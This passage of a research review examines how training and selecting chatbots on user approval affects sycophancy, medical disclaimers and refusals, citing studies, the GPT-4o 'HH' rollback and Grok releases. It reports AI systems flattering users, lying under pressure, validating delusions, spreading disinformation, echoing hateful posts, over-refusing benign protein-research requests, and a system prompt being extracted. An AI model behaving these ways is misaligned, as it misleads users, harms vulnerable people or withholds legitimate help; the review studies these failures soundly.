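In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to compete for customers, voters and readers by writing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The simplest method trained the model on the messages that the majority chose. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. Both methods train on approval, although each training example comes from a choice between two finished messages.

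The table gives results for the second method. The win rate compares the trained model with the same model before training, and GPT-4o judged which messages were harmful.

| Task and behaviour | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: harmful messages | Llama: win rate | Llama: harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
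| Elections: populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The most striking figure in the paper's summary is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, which reflects an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Most of the other changes are much smaller. Training Llama for sales, for instance, made about one more pitch in every 300 misleading. The summary also pairs some gains and harms from different training runs. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the run that produced the 14% rise gained 5.9 points in sales. For elections, it pairs the vote gain from a Llama run with the harms from a Qwen run whose vote gain was only half as large.

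Nine of the ten comparisons show more harm after training, which makes the direction of the changes more persuasive than their size. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell while the posts became more popular. Either result is possible under Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem, because optimisation increases falsehood only if false posts are over-represented among the winners. Llama started with far more disinformation than Qwen, but the two had similar levels after training. The audience may have tolerated some invention and disliked more than that, though two models are too few to establish this.

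El and Zou also asked real people to choose between pitches that Llama wrote before and after training. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the same share as the simulated customers. This supports using simulated customers to predict appeal. But El and Zou did not test whether people liked the misleading pitches, and very few pitches were misleading. Training could have made the pitches more appealing mainly by improving the writing, with a few false claims as a side effect.

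### Training for warmth

Meta's experiment made a chatbot more cheerful, so it matters whether a warmer style also increases sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They had a language model rewrite ordinary answers in a warmer style, then trained models on the results. They told it to keep every fact unchanged, add little length, and write as if to a trusted friend. The trained models became less accurate and more sycophantic.

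This study shows what can happen if the pursuit of approval leads to a warmer model, as it did at Meta, although the researchers neither trained models on approval nor selected them by it. The rewriting instructions also asked for reassurance and for validation of the user's feelings, so the models may have learned to agree from those parts and not from the friendly tone. Cheng and colleagues' experiment separated warmth from agreement and found that people rewarded agreement much more. A company might therefore be able to keep a friendly tone without accepting more sycophancy if it chooses its training examples carefully.

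### Whether preference data cause sycophancy

Many researchers blame sycophancy on the human preference data that companies use to train chatbots. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), the usual source for this view, found sycophancy in five AI assistants. It also found that both people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. These findings make preference data a plausible cause, but they don't show how sycophantic the assistants were before they were trained on it.

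*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned from example answers and then from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Because the developers publish a saved version after each stage of training, the paper could test whether the models at each stage abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, or validated people who asked for advice.

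Before preference training, each model already scored at least 92% as high on every sycophancy test as it did afterwards. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it in four others. Across all nine, sycophancy rose by an average of only 0.3 points. The largest increase late in training came instead from OLMo 3's final stage, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check. The rate at which it echoed users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during that stage.

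Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should pay more attention to the example answers. The models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference pairs, and the datasets most closely associated with sycophancy were all collections of such answers. However, other AI models wrote many of those examples, and those models had themselves been trained on preferences. Human approval could therefore have shaped the examples indirectly, and a study of these three models can't rule that out. The preferred answers in the pairs also looked more sycophantic than the rejected ones for all three models, so the preference data did encourage agreement, though weakly.

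In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that preference training had a much larger effect on OLMo 3, which Yang and colleagues had also tested. They asked the model multiple-choice questions that it could answer and then challenged its answers, for example by saying that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases before preference training and 32% afterwards. On Yang and colleagues' nearest equivalent test, the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%.

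OLMo 3 gave in much more often in Yang and colleagues' test even before preference training, which left less room for an increase. This can't fully explain the difference, because the odds of giving in rose by only 15% in that test, compared with about three and a half times in Blank and colleagues' test. The type of pressure may matter more. Yang and colleagues' simulated users supported their false claims with arguments and citations, whereas most challenges in Blank and colleagues' test were bare assertions. Preference training could have made OLMo 3 much more likely to give in to weak pressure, while it already gave in to strong pressure most of the time.

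Blank and colleagues also looked for the cause. In half of OLMo 3's preference data, one large model wrote all the preferred answers and a much smaller model wrote the rejected ones. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when challenged. But the data contained no clear examples of a model giving in, and when only one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. Training on pairs from the large and small models raised OLMo 3's rate to 35%. Reversing the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, lowered it to 0.6%.

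OLMo 3 apparently learned to resemble the large model in general, including its tendency to give in. Removing 60,000 suspicious examples didn't prevent this, because the signal was spread thinly through the data. Tülu 3's preferred answers came from a wider mix of models, and its sycophancy fell slightly during preference training, both in Blank and colleagues' test and in Yang and colleagues' test of giving in under pressure. Both studies therefore indicate that the effect of preference training varies and depends a lot on which answers the developers compare.

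Neither study tests whether users' votes cause sycophancy, because models rather than people supplied or judged most of the preference pairs for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Blank and colleagues' result does suggest how sycophancy could spread without anyone preferring it. In the model families they tested, larger and more capable models tended to give in more often, so a developer who always prefers answers from the more capable model may also pass on its sycophancy. Selecting finished versions could have a similar side effect if the candidates that write the best answers also give in most.

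### What human votes reward

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to compare the answers people chose and rejected in three public datasets. The votes came from Arena, from paid workers choosing the more helpful answer, and from annotators in five countries (the Community Alignment dataset). The researchers did not train a model on the votes or use them to select one.

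People had a weak tendency to choose the more agreeable answer. In Arena votes, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 28.4% of the time, less agreeable 19.8% of the time, and equally agreeable in the rest. So when one answer was more agreeable than the other, people chose it 59% of the time. That share was about the same for the paid workers but only 52% in Community Alignment.

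Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a true factual claim. But Arena voters preferred agreement even more strongly when the user had made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim. In those cases, they chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, compared with 14.2 points for true factual claims. In Community Alignment, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when the user had made a mistaken moral claim.

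This extends Pasch's evidence from Arena to pushback. It suggests that choosing versions by Arena votes would weaken pushback most on personal and moral questions, and that a different group of voters could remove the effect. But the comparison doesn't adjust for other qualities of the answers. The two answers in an Arena vote usually come from different models, and the more agreeable one may also have been better written.

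Approval from an AI judge can reward agreement, just as human votes can. In a separate experiment, the same researchers trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge. They told the judge to value qualities such as supportiveness or social harmony, choosing 20 that seemed likely to favour agreement. Models trained with these instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for models trained with the opposite instructions. When the researchers picked qualities at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. A company that replaces users with an AI judge can therefore still train for sycophancy, depending on how it words the judge's instructions.

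In a third test, which involved no training or selection, the researchers put a one-paragraph description of the user before the question and compared the answers of 14 finished models with and without it. Adding the description increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from almost nothing for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 points for GPT-4o mini. A company could therefore make its chatbot more sycophantic without changing the model, by adding a memory feature that users like, and an A/B test of the feature might show only that users came back more often.

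### Giving other people a veto

Advice about a quarrel can affect people other than the user who asks for it. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to take those people into account. For each question, a model listed the people whom the advice might affect, wrote several answers, and judged whether each person would find them acceptable. When a researcher asked whether to let an AI write their conference reviews, for example, the model listed the people who had written the papers, the senior reviewer and the researcher's partner. Training then favoured answers that everyone, including the user, could accept over answers that anyone would veto.

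This method trains models on simulated approval from several people instead of the user alone. Across four open models, it reduced endorsement of harmful plans from 34.4% to 3.4%. When an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the trained models took the user's side in 34.1% of cases, down from 75.0%. On general requests for advice, the gap between the models' and human advisers' endorsement rates fell from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points.

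As a side effect, the method sometimes made a model answer as if it were one of the injured parties and describe its own hurt feelings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues corrected this with another round of training. A harder problem for a company is that the people with a veto never rate the product. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave lower ratings to chatbots that criticised them, so a version trained with this method could easily lose an A/B test to the one it was meant to replace.

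## Case reports: releases where user metrics weighed against other evidence

In April 2025, OpenAI relied on good user metrics in deciding to release an update to GPT-4o, despite doubts from some of its own testers. This is the best-documented release of its kind because OpenAI published two accounts of it and many of the people involved later spoke to journalists. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

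### How OpenAI came to release HH

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update, each trained slightly differently. They gave the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests to some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day, according to four employees. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

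Model Behavior, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone, also tried HH. A team member told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI began releasing HH on 24 April and finished the next day.

Users soon complained about absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, GG. The rollback took about a day.

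The central point comes from OpenAI itself, which wrote that it launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", despite its testers' doubts. The claim that HH brought people back more often relies on anonymous sources, since OpenAI said only that the users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

The two accounts also differ over what the testers warned about. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal testing. The difference matters because a specific warning about a behaviour that OpenAI had already told its models to avoid is much stronger evidence to weigh against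 an A/B test than a vague feeling that something is off.

### What training caused and what the release decision caused

HH's sycophancy must have come from how OpenAI built it, since an A/B test doesn't change the versions it compares. The update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The Times reports a simpler finding from the internal investigation, that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. OpenAI has not published a comparison of HH with versions that each lacked one of the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

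The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it, and that it included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI first responded by changing the system prompt, and says this removed much of the problem. That is consistent with McLaughlin's remark, but a new prompt can also restrain a tendency that came from training.

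Releasing HH meant choosing it over the other finalists and over keeping GG. Suppose there were five finalists, and sycophancy had a correlation of 0.4 with the user metrics. By the selection formula, the winner would on average be only about half a standard deviation more sycophantic than the average finalist (0.4 × 1.16 = 0.46). Users would hardly have noticed that difference unless the finalists varied greatly in sycophancy. They noticed the change within a day or two, so it probably came mostly from training, and choosing HH over the other finalists may have added little.

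The choice between HH and GG mattered much more. OpenAI could have kept GG or spent longer on the testers' concerns, but it says the A/B results decided the matter. Training on user approval probably helped produce the problem, and user approval in the A/B test then helped lead OpenAI to release HH despite the testers' concerns.

It is still uncertain why users in the test preferred HH. HH also had better memory and fresher data, and OpenAI believed it was better at problem-solving. Cheng and colleagues' experiments make it likely that some of the preference was for agreement. Results by topic might show how much, but OpenAI has not published them. OpenAI also hasn't said whether HH refused fewer requests, so the case is evidence about pushback and not about refusals.

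### Whether return visits show usefulness

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. A spokesperson later repeated to the Times the company's argument that return visits show ChatGPT is useful.

If the four employees are right, users came back more often to HH, which OpenAI decided within days was a mistake. Selecting by daily return rates instead of thumbs would then have favoured the same version. But OpenAI hasn't said how long the test lasted. A longer one might have favoured GG, since people who return to a flattering chatbot for a week might tire of it within a few months.

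OpenAI also had some evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. It and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't establish that ChatGPT harmed its heaviest users, since lonely people may simply use chatbots more. But a company can't assume its most frequent users are the ones it helps most.

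Serious harm to a small group also barely changes return rates. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version had driven all of them away, the return rate would have fallen by at most 0.07 percentage points, and some of them might well have come back more often. In spring 2025 OpenAI had no other measure that would have revealed the harm, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

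### The version OpenAI went back to

Going back to GG did not end the sycophancy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to the Times these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding, so GG again became the default for hundreds of millions of people. Here OpenAI accepted some sycophancy to preserve capability rather than to improve user metrics.

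GG had caused much less public outcry than HH. People readily notice when a chatbot praises the idea of a soggy cereal cafe, and they can share a screenshot. They are less likely to notice when it sides with them a little too often in private conversations about their own lives. Public complaints led to a correction of the most obvious sycophancy within a week, but a milder form remained.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The cases don't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway. But HH was the default for only about four days, so it can't account for crises that developed over weeks or months. The milder version therefore deserves at least as much attention as the better-known HH.

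OpenAI can act faster when it has a measure of the problem. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 it withdrew a new version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI had no such monitor for sycophancy when it released HH.

### Local user preference optimization

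User preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before HH. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) traced their role back to the original model of May 2024. Low (2025) reposted the article in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. People who worked on the training said OpenAI used the results of side-by-side comparisons, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Inside the company, people called this method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

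Early versions that OpenAI had trained heavily in this way improved little on its internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one anonymously on LMArena, voters liked it far more than staff had expected. GPT-4o also increased the number of daily ChatGPT users, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Engineers therefore kept relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

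LUPO is a training method, but OpenAI's decision to keep using it after seeing that users liked the result was a form of selection. Selecting a method can have a more lasting effect than choosing one version over another. OpenAI repeats the later stages of training for each update, so a tendency that comes from the method will come back every time, while one that a single version happened to have may disappear from the next. This could explain why both GG and HH were sycophantic, though the Journal's sources don't say how much LUPO contributed to either.

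Almost all the evidence for this history comes from unnamed people, who may remember the warnings more clearly now that the warnings look right. The article doesn't report what the staff proposed instead, or whether they had measured a safety problem. OpenAI says it has since adjusted training so that user feedback doesn't have too much influence, and that it balances that feedback against expert review and safety testing.

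Court filings make stronger claims about the original launch. In June 2026, Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleged that Altman had overruled the safety team and cut months of testing to one week because OpenAI feared falling behind its competitors. It also alleged that GPT-4o used what it learned about people's mental states to keep them engaged. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman the same month (*Complaint*, 2026). A complaint sets out one side's case before a court has tested it. Even if OpenAI did rush testing, the cause could have been competition rather than user metrics. The A/B results and internal messages about HH would be much better evidence, and a lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce them.

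### Why GPT-4o came back

In August 2025, after more than a year of rewarding what users preferred, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. GPT-5 also pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the charity Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

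Many users objected, and OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. According to OpenAI (2026), some of them said they needed more time to move their work to the new model and preferred the old one's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI says this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The protests are poor evidence of how many people wanted a chatbot that agreed with them more, because GPT-5's launch changed several things at once. Platformer linked the backlash to the decision to cut off GPT-4o and other models immediately. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Goldman (2025) pointed to the new system that decided which model answered each question. People who had built their work around GPT-4o would have had reason to complain even if GPT-5 had been just as warm.

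OpenAI also brought GPT-4o back only as an option and left the less agreeable model as the default, so most people kept whatever protection it gave them. But the users who switched back to GPT-4o may have included many of those most attached to it. In a post on X quoted by Fortune (2026), one user wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. When it announced this two weeks earlier, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because most users didn't pay and so couldn't choose it, and those who could had to select it themselves. With around 800 million people using ChatGPT every week, 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people a day. The retirement shows that OpenAI was willing to remove a model some users valued, although such a small share of use gave it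 little commercial reason to keep it.

Updates to the newer models went in different directions. According to OpenAI's release notes, a January 2026 update made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and a February update made its tone more measured and grounded. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it also promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and preachy answers, and it did so in GPT-5.3 Instant. User feedback clearly influenced these releases, but descriptions of tone don't show whether the models corrected users less often.

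### Code Orange

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. According to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, Turley wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The Journal's article also reports the October code orange and says executives told staff to concentrate on growth. OpenAI had used the same label in the spring for its effort to fix sycophancy, according to the article.

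If the employees' account is accurate, managers had linked the safer model to lower use and set a target that rewarded higher use. This is evidence of pressure on later releases. It doesn't show that any release lost a protective behaviour as a result, since the company could also gain daily users through faster answers, better images or advertising.

Some of OpenAI's other decisions that month increased protection for users. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better and direct people to crisis services. It also reported that month a 65% cut in answers that didn't fully follow its mental health guidelines. In mid-October Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again. Users could choose a "candid" personality as well as a "friendly" one.

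In December Altman declared a "code red" and, according to the article that Low reposted, told staff in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The memo gave reaching the top of LMArena as an example goal. The Journal reports that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals and could now benefit from them. This was eight months after HH, so the episode had changed how OpenAI used user preferences but had not led it to rely on them less in general.

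### The end of automatic routing

GPT-5's router sent some questions to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering and is usually slower. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped this automatic routing for people on its free and cheapest paid plans. In a release note that Devicebase reproduces, OpenAI said the aim was "to maximize choice", since these users could still select the reasoning model themselves.

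The Decoder reports another reason, citing a source familiar with the matter who said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a difficult question. This is plausible, but it comes from one anonymous source, and cost could explain the decision equally well. Altman had said the router raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and those models are expensive to run. OpenAI told WIRED that it was responding to what users on these plans preferred.

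According to its release notes, OpenAI made a similar change in January 2026, when it reduced the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users prefer faster answers. Extra thinking resembles a safety behaviour that inconveniences users, in that they have to wait for it but may never learn which mistakes it prevented.

The rollback could also have affected people in distress, because OpenAI had earlier used the router to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. By October, however, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5 Instant handled these conversations just as well, and had begun sending them to that model. If GPT-5.2 Instant handled them equally well, ending the automatic switch to reasoning did these users little harm. The rollback more likely made answers to difficult questions less accurate for people who didn't know to select another model.

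### Grok 4.1

OpenAI never published HH's sycophancy scores, but xAI published Grok 4.1's in November 2025, on the same day it announced that users had preferred the new model in about 65% of blind comparisons. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a test in which the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. For example, the user asks which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, and guesses nitrogen when the answer is hydrogen. Grok 4 gave sycophantic answers in 7% of cases, while Grok 4.1 did so in 19% when it reasoned first and 23% when it answered directly.

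xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published the following April, added results from a new automated audit and scores for the next model.

| Behaviour (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong suggestion | 7% | 19–23% | 4% |
| Lying under pressure | 43% | 46–49% | 27% |
| Validating a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Cooperating with misuse in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |

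(The Grok 4.20 column is for its single-agent version, and xAI modified the test of lying before using it on that model.)

The increase in sycophancy is large, but the increase in lying is less certain. With 1,000 questions, chance could easily produce the difference between 43% and 46%, though probably not between 43% and 49%. The last row suggests that Grok 4.1 also became less likely to refuse, but nobody outside xAI could have seen this at launch. In the original model card, xAI reported that Grok 4.1 answered only 5–7% of plainly harmful requests, but there was no comparable figure for Grok 4 because, as xAI had discovered, its earlier cards covered only English prompts.

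Agreement with users' factual mistakes can't explain why so many users preferred Grok 4.1. If one message in twenty contains a mistaken belief, and Grok 4.1 accepts it 16 percentage points more often than the model it replaced, the two models would differ in this way on 0.8% of messages. Even if users chose the agreeing answer every time, this would raise Grok 4.1's win rate by only 0.4 points, and its actual win rate was almost 15 points above 50%. Most of the preference must have come from something else, such as better writing or a warmer tone.

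xAI's training may have made Grok more sycophantic as a side effect. The company used reinforcement learning, with other AI models as judges, to improve Grok's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. In one of its examples, a user misses their cat, and the new model replies with more affection and detail than the old one. That is a good answer to someone who is grieving, but Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic.

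It's unclear whether xAI selected Grok 4.1 because users preferred it, since the company hasn't said whether it used the comparisons on live traffic to decide which of its early builds to release. Those comparisons were also with "the previous production model", which may not have been the Grok 4 that xAI used for the sycophancy scores. xAI did document that it released a model that users preferred and that did worse than Grok 4 on its own sycophancy test. When Gizmodo asked about this, it received only an automatic reply.

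In the model card, xAI says that training against sycophancy made Grok 4.1 less sycophantic. This could be true compared with a Grok 4.1 that lacked the training, even though Grok 4.1 was still more sycophantic than Grok 4. xAI credits stronger training of this kind for Grok 4.20's greater tendency to correct users' delusions, which suggests that such training can work. But on a different sycophancy test, which compares answers to users with opposite beliefs, Grok 4.20 did about as badly as Grok 4 (35% and 36%). xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a sycophancy rate of 0.04%, but the benchmark had changed, so the figure isn't comparable with the 19–23% for Grok 4.1.

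### When the system prompt asks for engagement

A company can also make a chatbot more engaging by changing only its instructions. On 7 July 2025 xAI updated the code behind the Grok account that replies to posts on the social network X. Over the following hours the account praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes unprompted. xAI disabled it after 16 hours.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation. An update had accidentally brought back old instructions, and xAI experimented with their wording to find the lines responsible for the behavior. Those lines told Grok to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI concluded that they had led Grok to set aside its core values to engage the user,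 and to echo hateful posts when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

xAI published no measurements from these experiments, so the effect of asking for engagement is hard to separate from that of inviting offence. Its explanation also directs attention to a coding accident and away from how it had trained a model that would follow such instructions so far. And according to xAI the lines came back by mistake, so no user metric selected them in July.

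An instruction to copy the user's tone could still win an A/B test, and the prompt that Pliny extracted from GPT-4o contained a similar one. In most conversations, copying the user's tone is harmless and probably makes the chatbot more pleasant. The harm appears mainly when the user is hateful, deluded or in crisis, and those conversations are too rare to move the average much. Grok's replies were public, which helped people notice the problem within a day. In private conversations, the same instruction could do harm for much longer before anyone else found out.

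## Measurements of released models over time

If users' preferences decided which versions companies released, and nothing else changed, chatbots should refuse, warn and disagree less than they used to. Medical disclaimers did nearly disappear between 2022 and 2025, but refusals have both risen and fallen, and some recent models are less sycophantic than their predecessors.

A trend in released models does not by itself reveal how a company selected them, because

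released rate = average rate among the candidates + the winner's difference from that average.

Training and policy mostly determine how the average candidate behaves, while selection determines how far the released version differs from that average. Suppose better training raises the average candidate's rate of correcting mistaken users from 60% to 70%, and a user metric then picks a winner 3 points below average. If the last release corrected 60% of mistaken users, outsiders will see a gain of 7 points, even though selection lowered the rate by 3. A decline could also come entirely from training. Outsiders usually see only the released model's rate, so they have to judge whether selection contributed to a trend by how well other explanations fit.

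### Medical disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) reports the clearest decline. The researchers collected 500 health questions that people type into search engines, covering symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025, they put each question three times to models released since 2022. Old and new models answered the same questions, so changes in the test prompts can't explain the decline.

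They counted a disclaimer only if the model said explicitly that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

| Release year | Models | Average share of answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo only | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (16.5%), GPT-4 Turbo (14.7%), Grok Beta (6%) | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Nine models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash (57.2%), Claude 3 Opus (7.3%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2.5%) | 7.5% |
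| 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2.1%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.8%), GPT-4.5 (0%), Grok 3 (0%) | 0.97% |

The paper fits a straight line to these averages and reports a statistically significant fall of 8.1 percentage points a year. But the line is fitted to only four points, and the first comes from a single model. The 2024 average also depends heavily on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The other eight models average about 1.3%, so most developers' models had almost stopped giving disclaimers a year earlier than the table suggests.

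The decline also appears among OpenAI's models alone, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to zero for GPT-4.5. The researchers also showed models 1,500 medical images and asked questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" The May 2024 version of GPT-4o gave a disclaimer for 11.7% of mammograms, the August version for 1.7% and the November version for none. OpenAI was reportedly training GPT-4o on users' side-by-side choices in this period, and Arena voters penalised technical caveats. Selection or training on user preferences could therefore have removed these disclaimers, but nobody has published a comparison of candidate versions that would show whether it did.

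The image results are less consistent than the paper's summary implies. The summary reports that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. The paper's figures for the four 2025 models average about 10%, roughly half the 2023 rate.

Developers may also have dropped disclaimers because their models had improved. Models that interpreted the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), but newer models differ from older ones in many other ways that could also explain this. Sharma and colleagues argue that even an accurate model is no substitute for a doctor, and they want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer adapted to how serious the question is.

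It is harder to tell how much protection users lost. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so telling a user with a cold which symptoms should send him to a clinic would not count, but saying that the chatbot is an AI, which most users already know, would. The early disclaimers were also oddly distributed. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them in 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines and their interactions, where a mistake can do immediate harm.

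Disclaimers for images were more closely related to risk. GPT-4 Turbo gave a disclaimer for 34% of all mammograms and for 52% of those in the category most suggestive of cancer. Losing those disclaimers probably harmed users more. The tests used the companies' developer interfaces, so answers in the apps may have differed.

### Why a refusal rate misranks safety

Refusals are harder to summarise than disclaimers because models available at the same time differ so widely. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 requests for help with protein research. Their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

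The requests came in sets of three that described the same task with different targets. In one set, the user wanted to design a protein that binds tightly to a human receptor, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin. The researchers called these targets benign, borderline and dual-use, meaning that the research could be used for both good and harm. They sent each request five times, and a panel of three AI models judged nearly all the answers.

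The last column of the table is Youden's J, the refusal rate for dual-use requests minus the rate for benign ones. A model that refused every dual-use request and no benign one would score 1, and a model that refused everything would score 0.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | All refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
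| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 |

Kimi K2.6 refused most often, but its refusals barely depended on the target. Grok 4.20 refused half as often and best distinguished dual-use requests from benign ones. If users' preferences pushed Kimi towards Grok's pattern, its refusal rate would halve and it would lose only a little protection.

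J also has a weakness, because it treats every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, even though these requests kept a legitimate research purpose. A protein that binds a toxin, for example, might be useful as an antidote. Weidener and colleagues therefore also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful aim. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of the attempts, compared with only 17% for the dual-use requests. If J is calculated from the openly harmful requests instead, Gemini rises from eighth place to second. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts, so their low refusal rates do reflect a lack of protection.

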